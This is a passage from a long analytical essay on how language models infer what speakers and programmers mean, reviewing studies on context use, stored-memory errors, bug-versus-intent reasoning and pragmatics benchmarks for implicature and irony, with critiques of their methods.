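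The figure for sarcasm comes from 690 lines of television comedy, where actors may exaggerate their delivery, and the text models saw only one sentence at a time. Some sarcasm is obvious on paper, such as saying a dog smells amazing after it rolls in garbage. "I really love this place!" could be sincere or sarcastic, but a reader who knew that the speaker had just found a cockroach in the bed would not need to hear it. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) offers some support for this. In English audiobooks, the words and the text before them together shared more information with the narrator's delivery than the words alone did. Written context can therefore probably restore part of what the voice conveyed.

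A transcriber could also add "sarcastically", but that note would be an interpretation, and a model that read it would inherit any mistake. Other context may never be written down, such as the skills and habits that Searle called the Background, or what everyone in a shared workplace can see. Photographs and recordings can supply some of this. But if the manager has not decided which report she wants, no record of her circumstances will settle what she meant.

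### What models do with the context they get

For an ideal reader, more context never increases uncertainty on average, because $H(M \mid U, C)$ cannot be larger than $H(M \mid U)$. Language models are not ideal readers, and recent tests show that they often fail to use information they have been given.

Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, tested seven models on dropped pronouns with the surrounding text supplied. For two of the models, they varied the amount of text from one sentence on each side to four. This mostly made no difference, although one became better at finding where pronouns were missing and the other became worse at several tasks. Marking where pronouns were missing helped much more, raising the share that DeepSeek-R1 translated correctly into English from 35.6% to 79.0%. In one passage, "I was just thinking of Uncle" became "He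 says he misses uncle." The marks don't show whom the pronouns refer to, so the model must have been able to infer most of them from what it already had. These are not the newest models, and Li and colleagues note that even trained linguists find it difficult to spot missing pronouns.

Models also have trouble when the context arrives gradually. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance fell by 39% on average, and models that made an early mistake did not recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the experiment on four of the tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. They report that GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with the complete instruction and 48.5% when it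 came in pieces.

Liu and colleagues explain this with their own entropy argument: users leave out information, models fill the gap with what an average user would want, and larger models cannot fix this because the missing information is not in the conversation. That may be true of many real conversations, but it fits their experiment badly. Human checkers had confirmed that the pieces together meant the same as the original instruction. Liu and colleagues then had another model rewrite the conversation as a single request before GPT-5.2 answered, which raised its score to 72.6%. The rewriting model could not have recovered information that was missing from the conversation. It followed general rules drawn from a few earlier examples, such as collecting the facts the user had given and ignoring the assistant's own speculation.

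With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, a system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised the score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while rewriting raised it to 73.9%. So the main difficulty in these tests was working out what the user's statements meant together, rather than remembering them. The simulated user never corrected the model's wrong assumptions, though many real users would.

A good reader should recognise when the context isn't enough to show what the writer meant. *It Depends* (2025) gave models questions such as "Why can it fly?" where "it" could refer to more than one thing. The models often committed to one reading or answered for all of them, instead of hedging or asking what the user meant.

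### Context that misleads

Too much attention to context can be as harmful as too little. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation around it. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father asks a daughter playing a game, but an admission when a panicked student asks her classmates. Models had to choose the implied meaning from five options. On 400 hard cases, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged about 88%.

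The gap is partly due to how Arai and Ren chose the cases. They kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed, then picked the hard ones partly because models and people disagreed about them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. In one case that a model got wrong, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, whether the child could turn the volume down. People took this as a request to turn it down, but the model chose "I apologize for not considering your love for music." That answer gives the sheepish expression far too much weight.

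Stored memories cause similar errors in personal assistants, which keep notes on a user's preferences and add them to later prompts. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for audio to help with sleep and gets fast music, because the assistant has a note that the user likes strong rhythms. Feng and colleagues gave four models a request and one stored preference, and told them to judge whether the preference applied. When it was irrelevant, people correctly said to ignore it 86% of the time, but the models did so only 6% to 38%, with GPT-5 at 12%. They conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but the smallest of the four had the lowest score, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

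Other studies have found the same problem. In an example from *PersistBench* (2026), a user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration and the assistant warns about the user's fear of deep water. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that adding memories made assistants wrongly defer to the user's opinions more often, with the rate rising from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models put more attention (the weight a network gives each token) on retrieved memories than on the request itself, even after allowing for length. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but this finding is consistent with the others.

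Feng and colleagues reduced these errors by having the model consider how a user with a particular intent would have phrased the request. In effect, the model considers both how likely each intent is, given the information about the user, and how likely someone with that intent would be to use those words. Someone who likes strong rhythms might well want fast music, but would be unlikely to ask for it by requesting something to fall asleep to. According to Feng and colleagues, this fixed about 80% of the bad responses they had collected from a commercial assistant, even though the stored preferences were still in the prompt.

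## Whether a reader must know the subject to tell mistakes from intentions

Feng and colleagues' method works as long as people's words fit their intentions, but people also make mistakes. A correct program's behaviour shows what its programmer wanted, but if the program has a bug, a reader has to separate what she wanted from what went wrong. On one view, only somebody who knows the subject can do that.

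### What a reader of `last_three` needs to know

The function `last_three` returns two items. Either its author meant three and slipped in the body, or she meant two and the name is wrong. Imagine a reader who starts out thinking these equally likely. He also knows that authors like this one make such slips in 2% of functions and leave a wrong name on 0.2%. Bayes' rule compares how often each history would produce the mismatch:

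$$P(\text{meant three} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.002} \approx 0.91$$

Another author might work for a company that tests its code thoroughly. Tests catch wrong digits but not misleading names, so perhaps only 0.1% of her functions have a slip in the body, while 1% have a wrong name. The same calculation then gives a 9% chance that the slip is in the body. These rates are invented, but they show that the right repair can depend on who wrote the code. Given identical code, the reader should change the digit for the first author and the name for the second.

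Knowing the subject also affects the reader's initial estimate of what the author meant. If the rest of the program compares each reading with the one before it, a function that returns two items would be more useful than one that returns three. A reader who therefore started out thinking "two" was nine times as likely as "three" would end up only 53% sure that the first author meant three, instead of 91%.

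A reader who doesn't know what `xs[-2:]` returns can't begin the calculation. He might think it covers positions −2, −1 and 0, count three items, and see no conflict with the name. If asked what the author wanted, he would say three. For the first author he would probably be right, though he hadn't noticed anything wrong. The author may have had the same false belief about Python, and a reader who knows that beginners often have it would put the chance of a mistake in the body higher than 2%.

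To tell a mistake from an intention, a reader needs to know both what would have been right and how that kind of writer goes wrong. An expert who has never taught beginners may know what is right but not much about the mistakes beginners make.

### Why watching people is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn an author's habits without further assumptions, however long he watches her. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which measures how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. They suppose that the observer already knows her policy $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every situation, and is looking for a pair $(p, R)$ that satisfies $p(R) = \pi$.

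For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$, because a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever the rewards are. Even complete knowledge of what somebody does therefore doesn't rule out any goals.

The usual response to this kind of problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation. They argue that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are very simple. Each of the following fits everything a programmer does:

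| What she wants | How she acts |
|---|---|
| Exactly what she does at each moment | She always does what she most wants |
| Nothing | She behaves this way regardless |
| To avoid everything she does | She always does what she least wants |

The first account implies that nobody has ever written a bug. Anyone who knows $\pi$ can construct any of these accounts with a few more lines of code, and every explanation of her behaviour has to contain the information in $\pi$ anyway, so hardly any explanation could be simpler. A sensible account is longer because it has to specify which mistakes she makes and when. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and a sensible account would have to include the fact that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

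A sensible account also has an opposite that is about as simple. Define a planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. So a programmer who wants working code and is fairly good at writing it behaves exactly like a saboteur who wants broken code and is fairly bad at producing it.

This argument is not a complete proof, because the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex. Human observers face the same problem, yet they often agree about each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption.

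A language model may be able to learn such assumptions from text. People write things like "Sorry, I meant Tuesday", teachers correct essays, and programmers attach notes such as "fix wrong index" to their changes. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer couldn't take these remarks at face value without assuming something about people, because to him they are just more behaviour. But a model that has learned to predict the remarks has presumably learned a good deal about what people count as mistakes and what they count as intended, at least in subjects where they write down their corrections.

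### Assuming that people go wrong in particular ways

An observer who makes an assumption about how people err can sometimes infer a goal that their behaviour seems to contradict. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs and temptation. They multiply the value of a reward by $1/(1 + kd)$, where $d$ is the delay before it arrives and $k$ is how strongly the person discounts the future. If $k$ is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the thirtieth day comes.

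In one example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Her route suggests that she preferred the cafe and gave in to temptation, because if she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a branch nearer to where she started. In another example, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A program that does not allow for temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as chance. The program that Evans and colleagues wrote gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. That is only slightly above even, which seems right, since she may just like donuts.

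People reason in a similar way. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain Alice's route, or someone else's detour around the donut shop, and the participants rated temptation as the best explanation. However, they had already seen two visits that suggested a preference for the cafe, so they did not have to infer that preference from a single lapse.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people plan only a few steps ahead. In one of its games, a character in a maze wants one of three gems and has to unlock doors with keys that each work only once. The character uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys, and fails to get the gem. A method that assumed all goals were achievable could not explain this. The paper's program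 generates short-sighted plans for reaching each gem, keeps those that fit the moves so far, and correctly infers that the character wants the blue gem.

Over ten games, several with detours or failures, the program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people. A method that treated errors as random noise in each move correlated at only 0.51.

The program was more accurate when its model of planning matched how the players planned. In a game where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it identified the right word 87% of the time after three-quarters of the moves if simulated players planned as the model assumed. Accuracy fell to 43% when they used a cruder way of judging their progress, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say such drops are partly due to the players behaving more randomly. With five real people, accuracy was 73%. The program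 also had the rules of the game and a complete list of possible goals, which is much more than a reader of somebody else's code normally has.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) builds on this work by distinguishing mistakes in goals, plans and actions. Any of these could explain `last_three`. The programmer might have typed the wrong digit, or planned badly because she believed that `-2` would give her three items. Or her goal might have been wrong, because three days of temperatures required six readings. Changing the 2 to a 3 would fix the first two mistakes. In the last case, it would give her the function she had decided to write, but she would still lack the data she needed.

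### How little some cases require

Readers can recognise some mistakes without knowing the subject. If an email says "I've attached the photos" and nothing is attached, the recipient doesn't need to know anything about photography to see that the sender made a mistake.

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, found something similar in children who could hardly talk. An adult showed 18-month-olds five toys they had never seen, and tried and failed to do something with each one. For example, he tried to pull a wooden dumbbell apart, but his hand kept slipping off the end. When the ten children in this group got the toys, they did what he had been trying to do in 40 of 50 trials. Ten others who had seen him succeed did it in 38 of 50. Children who had seen no demonstration did it in 12 of 50, and those who had only seen him handle the toys in other ways did it in 10 of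 50.

In a second experiment, Meltzoff showed some children a person whose hands slipped off the dumbbell, and others a pair of mechanical pincers that slipped off it in much the same way. Of the children who watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the pincers. He concluded that children of this age interpret what people do in terms of goals, but not what objects do.

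Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suggested that the children might have worked out what to do from the toys themselves. Some infants saw each toy before and after the act, while a screen hid the adult's hands. Others saw the important parts placed next to each other, with no attempt to complete the act. Within 20 seconds of getting the toys, both groups completed the act as often as infants who had watched the adult fail.

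The finding with the screen is not very surprising, because those infants had seen the finished result. The other finding is harder for Meltzoff to explain, because those infants had seen neither success nor failure. But Huang and colleagues still have to explain why the pincers had so little effect, although Meltzoff tried them with only one toy.

Even if Meltzoff is right, his subjects weren't complete novices. The toys were new to them, but an 18-month-old has pulled many things apart, put many things into containers, and learned quite a lot about what people do with their hands. The study therefore shows that ordinary experience can be enough for an ordinary task. It gives no reason to think somebody who has never programmed could find the slip in `last_three`.

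### Copying a mistake or correcting it

Two models could infer the same things about what an author wanted and how careless she was, and still write different text. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a careless programmer's code with similar mistakes. Post-training mostly rewards it for writing the program she was trying to write, which is what would help her.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, studied models that had learned mainly by prediction. They asked each model to finish a program, given a description of the problem and the first part of a solution in which they had reversed one operator. In one example, a function that should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero subtracts each amount instead of adding it.

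CodeGen-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, wrote programs that passed the tests 54.9% of the time when given a correct partial draft, 3.1% when the draft contained a reversed operator, and 9.3% when there was no draft. Real mistakes from programming contests had a similar effect, with scores of 37.8% for correct drafts, 4.3% for flawed ones and 8.6% for none.

The author's intent was clear here because the description specified what the program should do. The models were at a disadvantage because they could only add to the draft, not change it, although Dinh and colleagues note that a correct completion was often still possible.

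Dinh and colleagues found that the most common problem, in 90% of instances, was that the models gave their usual completions, as if the operator were still correct. One might have expected them to imitate a careless programmer instead. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the models were insensitive to small changes or fell back on common patterns. The models could also have recognized the programmer's intention despite the slip, since such a completion may fit that intention and fail only because an earlier line doesn't. This is less plausible, because a reader who had noticed the slip would have tried to make up for it.

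Dinh and colleagues recommend treating a draft as "a hint of user intent" and suggesting changes to it. They had a second model rewrite the line containing the most surprising token, the one whose probability fell furthest below that of the most likely alternative. This raised CodeGen-2B's score on altered drafts from 3.1% to 24.9%, but lowered its score on correct ones from 54.9% to 49.6%. A repair tool applied to the finished programs halved the score on correct drafts, to 27.7%. A surprising token is only weak evidence of a mistake, since programmers also do unusual things on purpose.

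*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) examines code with a history of real bugs. In one example, GPT-3.5 completes the code by repeating the faulty call that the programmers originally wrote. The paper points out that the training data often contain both the buggy version and the corrected one, so a model may have memorised the wrong one, which would be a failure of recall more than of interpretation. GPT-3.5 and the models that Dinh and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and current coding agents can edit earlier lines and run tests. These results show that learning to predict code did not guarantee that a model would handle bugs correctly, but they are a poor guide to how often today's systems make the same errors.

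### When averaging removes mistakes

A model trained only to imitate a group of people can sometimes do better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the moves in online chess games between players below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The one trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best of those players.

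The improvement appeared only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model makes each move as often as it predicts players would. Near zero, it almost always makes the most likely move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six bad ones. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time.

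Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, copying the average of a group can't beat its best member, but taking something like a majority vote sometimes can. The vote helps when players make different mistakes, but if most of them make the same mistake, the vote repeats it. The researchers think the third network didn't improve because the games it learned from were less varied.

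This can look like reading intent, because the network makes the move that a weak player was presumably trying to find. But Zhang and colleagues claim only "denoising of errors", and their explanation doesn't require the network to know what any player wanted. The vote works because nearly all the players have the same goal and, in enough positions, the good move is more popular than any particular bad one. If a mother deliberately left her queen undefended so that her daughter could take it, the network would still replace her move with a better one.

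A majority vote would likewise change the 2 in `last_three` to a 3, whoever the author was, because most functions with that name presumably return three items. With the rates given earlier, that would be right 91% of the time for the author who mistypes digits and 9% for the one who leaves old names in place. Averaging often gives the right interpretation because it recovers what people usually want, but it ignores how a particular author differs from the rest.

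### Whether more capable models read intent better

A model with more knowledge of programming should be better at detecting that something is wrong, just as a reader who knows Python is better at spotting the problem in `last_three`. It is less clear whether the model would also be better at identifying what the author meant.

The study by Dinh and colleagues allows a rough comparison, though only between models that are tiny by current standards. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of two families, CodeGen and InCoder. These are the scores on the contest problems:

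| Model | No draft | Flawed draft | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0.9 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 8.6% | 4.3% | 4.3 |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.7 |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 6.4% | 1.8% | 4.6 |

In both families, the larger model wrote more correct programs, but the flawed draft also lowered its score by more percentage points, both on the contest problems and on the problems with a reversed operator. As a proportion of their scores without a draft, the larger models lost more on the contest problems and slightly less on the reversed-operator problems. So the larger models were better programmers, but there is no clear sign that they were less easily misled by someone else's mistake.

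Current models program far better than these and are much more likely to notice the conflict in `last_three`. But noticing the conflict isn't enough to determine whether the name or the digit is wrong. A model with a strong sense of what is normal might be quicker to treat an unusual choice as an error. For the company that tests its code, knowing that wrong names are ten times as common there as wrong digits would help more, and a model can't learn that by becoming better at Python.

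A fair test would take models of different ability in one subject and show them both mistakes and unusual choices made on purpose. A model that corrected everything unusual would do well on the mistakes but badly on the deliberate choices. Dinh and colleagues came close to this test by scoring their repair methods on correct drafts as well as flawed ones, but most of the correct drafts were ordinary solutions, which gave a reader little reason to suspect a mistake.

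## Tests of implied meaning in ordinary language

Most tests of how well models interpret people consist of a very short story and a multiple-choice question. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, wrote a story about Betsy, who has been to a talent show in which a friend called Alex took part. Somebody asks her how Alex's performance was, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The reader has to choose between four accounts of what she meant:

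1. The performance was dull.
2. Alex sang a song.
3. Betsy is fond of talent shows.
4. Betsy loves Alex.

The first answer is the implicature, because Betsy could easily have said the performance was good, and probably would have if she had thought so. A reader who stops at the literal meaning would choose the second, and one who picks anything that fits the topic could choose the third. The fourth could mislead a reader who has noticed that the answers to such questions are usually unspoken feelings but can't tell which feeling this remark conveys.

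Betsy gives a different reply in each version of the story:

| Betsy's reply | What the test counts as her meaning |
|---|---|
| "Alex sang a song." | The performance was dull. |
| Alex "produced a series of sounds corresponding roughly to the score of an aria" | The performance was not very good. |
| "Danny's performance was excellent." | She doesn't want to talk about Alex's performance. |
| "Alex caused the audience to laugh." | Alex made people laugh by accident. |
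| "Alex performed really well." | Alex performed really well. |

The last version is a check on the others. A model that always avoided the option repeating Betsy's words would get it wrong.

### Early results

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether models could interpret indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. In one example, Bob asks Alice whether she will have some cake with him, and she says, "But that was a huge meal we just had." People got about 86% of these right, and guessing would get 50%. Most kinds of model did little better than guessing, including those that had only learned to predict text. The exceptions were models fine-tuned on instructions written for individual examples, rather than one instruction for a whole set of similar tasks. GPT-4 matched people when its prompt included some worked examples and it reasoned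 step by step.

The scores don't show whether Andreas is right that predicting text teaches a model to infer what writers want. Fine-tuning could have given the models this ability, or pretraining could have given it to them and fine-tuning taught them to use it when answering questions.

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) covered seven areas, including irony, metaphor, deceit and indirect requests. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane says, "The latte is unbelievable here." The right answer is that Jane doesn't want to discuss it, and one of the wrong answers is that the man makes unbelievable lattes. The largest models scored well, and when they were wrong they tended to choose the literal meaning, as people did. They fell furthest behind people on humour,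 irony and remarks like Jane's that break the normal rules of conversation.

Other researchers have given language models psychological tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on irony, hints and false beliefs, but worse on faux pas. In a typical faux pas story, a woman says her friend's curtains are horrible, without knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 often declined to say whether the speaker knew, but it answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know. Llama 2 did better than people on the original faux pas test, but it still said that the speaker didn't know when the researchers changed the story to suggest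 that she did.

Tomer Ullman had already shown why such changes matter in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He was responding to a claim that GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tests. In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model correctly predicts that she will believe it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so this result is weak evidence about whether current models would make the same mistake, but the same objection applies to any test made up of familiar stories.

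### Where newer models stand

In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models in English and Mandarin and got the most favourable recent results. The best model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, averaged 97% on English items that researchers had written for the purpose, most of them similar to the one about Jane. It also answered 86% of the English yes-or-no items correctly, without worked examples and with its built-in reasoning off or at a minimum. Those items came from the collection of dialogues that Ruis and colleagues had used.

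Cao and colleagues also took longer exchanges from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*, and gave them to ten native speakers of each language. Every model did worse on these than on the purpose-written items, but Gemini still beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks. "Broken maxims" are remarks like Jane's. The scores are percentages:

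| Task | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Llama-3.3-70B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 78 | 27 | 66 |
| English irony | 95 | 48 | 85 |
| English broken maxims | 87 | 47 | 79 |
| Chinese humour | 85 | 10 | 66.5 |
| Chinese irony | 95 | 35 | 90 |
| Chinese broken maxims | 90 | 23 | 91 |

Each task had only 20 items, so some of Gemini's leads amount to two extra correct answers. But the difference between Gemini and Llama is far too large to be due to chance, so general claims about how well language models handle irony are unsafe.

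Together, the eight models chose the literal option in a larger share of their mistakes than people did. In Chinese irony, 76% of the models' mistakes were literal, compared with 15% of people's. Telling models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering made their mistakes less literal, but in the purpose-written items they moved towards other wrong answers. A test therefore needs options like the last two in the Betsy item.

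Arai and Ren tested models by keeping a question the same and changing the situation around it. They found models making the opposite mistake. In one case, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself" as the meaning.

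People averaged 88% on the hard cases, but the way Arai and Ren chose the right answers favors a high score. They counted the majority's choice as right and required at least four of five people to agree on it. If the 88% comes from those same people, it could not have been lower than 80%.

### Recognising an implicature and giving it up

Speakers can withdraw an implicature, so a good reader should be able to revise an interpretation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 271 items. In their example, Bo asks Aya whether he can help with anything, and she says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This suggests that Bo could buy them. She then withdraws that suggestion by adding, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

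The researchers asked each model whether the implied statement was true or false, before and after the second remark. A model recognised the implicature if it favoured "true" at first, and recognised the cancellation if it then gave "true" a lower probability. Models did fairly well on invented two-line dialogues, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning recognised 81% of the implicatures and people recognised 91%. They did much worse on 50 items from real telephone conversations. These are the percentages for those 50:

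| | Implicature | Cancellation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 92 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 44 | 36 | 34 |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning | 42 | 84 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78 | 66 | 48 |

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models have not reached a human understanding of unspoken beliefs. That may be right, but the comparison with people is not entirely fair. "True" was the correct answer to every recognition question, so a model could score well just by tending to answer "true". The small Qwen 3 4B matched people, while the even smaller Qwen 3 0.6B scored zero on all four types of item, as would a model that always answered "false".

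People also faced an easier standard. They rated how likely each implied statement was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted an implicature as recognised if the ratings were above each person's own average. Half of the items each person rated included a cancellation, which lowered that average. A person could therefore think an implied statement was slightly more likely to be false than true and still be counted as recognising it.

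Another problem with GPT-5.4's cancellation scores is that the researchers could not read its probabilities directly, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If it answered "false" all ten times before the cancellation, its estimate was already zero and could not fall. Of the 22 telephone implicatures it did recognise, it lowered its estimate for 17 (77%), while people did so for 36 of 39 (92%). GPT-5.4 is therefore still behind people, but by much less than its 36% score suggests.

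"False" may not always have been a mistake. In one telephone call, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course," and the test counts this as implying that they play golf near home. A person might reasonably answer "false" because that doesn't follow.

The most useful part of the study is a control in which the models saw only the implied statement, without the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B answered "true" for 64% of the telephone items, slightly more than when it could read the conversations. It also got every item about the word "some" right without seeing the remark, presumably because the statement had the form "some, but not all", which is how people normally use "some". Without the conversations, GPT-5.4 with reasoning fell from 44% to 20% on the telephone items and from 81% to 44% on the invented dialogues. So GPT-5.4 was using what the speakers said, but Llama's score on the telephone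 items is not evidence that Llama was.

These results are hard to reconcile with Gemini's success at television dialogue. The models, question formats, and speakers all differed. Scriptwriters choose lines so that an audience will get the point, whereas people on the telephone only need to understand each other.

### Choosing a meaning and giving a reply

In real use, a model has to reply to people rather than choose from a list of possible meanings. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, used the same items to compare how models reply with how they judge replies. They didn't test irony or implicature. One of their tasks used German political questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" The model had to reject the assumption in its own reply and, separately, judge whether someone else's reply had rejected it.

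Many of the 14 models did better as listeners. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption only 2% of the time, but as a listener it judged just over 30% of replies correctly. Guessing would do about as well, because there were three possible judgements. The listener's task was also easier, because the prompt stated the false assumption, and noticing it is most of the difficulty.

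In another task, the models had to choose between words such as "the" and "a", where "a sun" would wrongly suggest that there are several. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word, but they were 14 and 18 percentage points less accurate, respectively, at judging sentences where the word was already filled in. How well a model judges sentences is therefore a poor guide to how it will reply.

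Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, found that people rated models' replies as better and more relevant when prompts told the models to look for the user's implied purpose. For example, someone who writes "I don't know how to start this assignment" probably wants advice on starting it. The prompts also contained other guidance, so the improvement may not be entirely due to better interpretation.

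### Explaining Grice to the model

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a short summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and asked models to follow it when reasoning. They tested the models on five of the seven areas from Hu and colleagues. Every model's accuracy rose by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. Phi-4 gained the most and reached the human level, which GPT-4o exceeded. Only mentioning the theory by name raised the accuracy of larger models by about 1 to 3 points.

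The summary helped most clearly with irony. It didn't always help with the items that illustrate Grice's own maxims, so it probably didn't simply give away the test. Sato and colleagues suggest that the theory helps models retrieve relevant knowledge they already contain.

Some of the gain may come from following a procedure, regardless of its content. Tsvilodub and colleagues had models check which of Grice's maxims a reply broke, propose several interpretations and match them to the answer options. This worked better than asking for the answer directly, but so did a version that replaced the maxims with irrelevant statements, such as that the reply "provides evidence that Paris is in France", though its gain was smaller. Strong models seem to gain little from being told how to interpret people. The procedure mostly helped the weaker models and did little for GPT-4o, and Gemini-3.5-Flash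 did slightly worse in PILAPS when prompted to reason first, either generally or about the speaker's mind.

### What a high score shows

Models may have seen some of these test items in training. Hu and colleagues' items are public, and four of the more recent studies described above reuse at least some of them. The scripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are also online. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, but they kept the wording of the dialogue, and the right answer in the humour task was the original punchline. A model that had memorised the script could choose the punchline without understanding the joke. This might explain part of Gemini's lead over people in humour, though Llama was presumably trained on many television scripts too and scored only 27%.

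The question can also give away the answer. In one prompt, Ruis and colleagues told the model that Alice "responds with an implicature", so the model didn't have to notice that there was one. In the Betsy item, the first option is the only one about how good the performance was, so a model could choose it from the question alone, without reading Betsy's reply. Multiple choice always makes the task easier, because the options already include the right interpretation.

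Some remarks, such as "Can you pass the salt?", are so common that a model can learn what they mean as it would learn a word, with little need to interpret them. In PILAPS, the small Llama-3.2-3B got 88% of the English indirect requests right, but only 23% of the purpose-written jokes. On Chinese versions of the same requests, its score fell by 51 points to 37%, while its average over all the tasks fell by only 15 points. It had therefore probably learned English ways of asking for things, but not much about what people want.

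Human readers often disagree about the right answer. Native speakers chose the original punchline only about two-thirds of the time, so a model that beats them at humour is mostly agreeing more often with the scriptwriters. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had two linguists check whether 53 implicatures were plausible, the linguists agreed on 85%. But both accepted nearly everything, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked people how natural various interpretations were as something the speaker might want to convey. People rated the literal interpretations, which the test counts as wrong, above those a model had proposed, and rated the model's interpretations about the same as the official right answers.

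Betsy and the others in these tests are fictional, so nobody can ask them what they meant. The closest thing to a speaker's intent is what the story's author had in mind. In Arai and Ren's test, the author was GPT-4o, which wrote each situation to convey a particular meaning. Most people picked that meaning in only 27% of the hard cases, which Arai and Ren chose partly for this kind of disagreement. Arai and Ren counted the people as right. That is sensible, since a badly written story may not convey what its author intended, but the test therefore measures agreement with other readers.

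### A better test

Arai and Ren's design is the best of these for separating inference about a speaker from learned association. Each wrong option is a meaning the same question could have in another situation, so a model that has learned only what people usually mean by "Have you done your homework?" will choose the same answer every time and mostly be wrong. However, the situations often describe the speaker's manner, which weakens the design. The father in the homework case asks "sternly", and a model could associate that word with a rebuke without inferring what he wants.

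A stricter version would change only what the speaker knows or wants. Suppose that Betsy says "Alex sang a song" in all of these situations:

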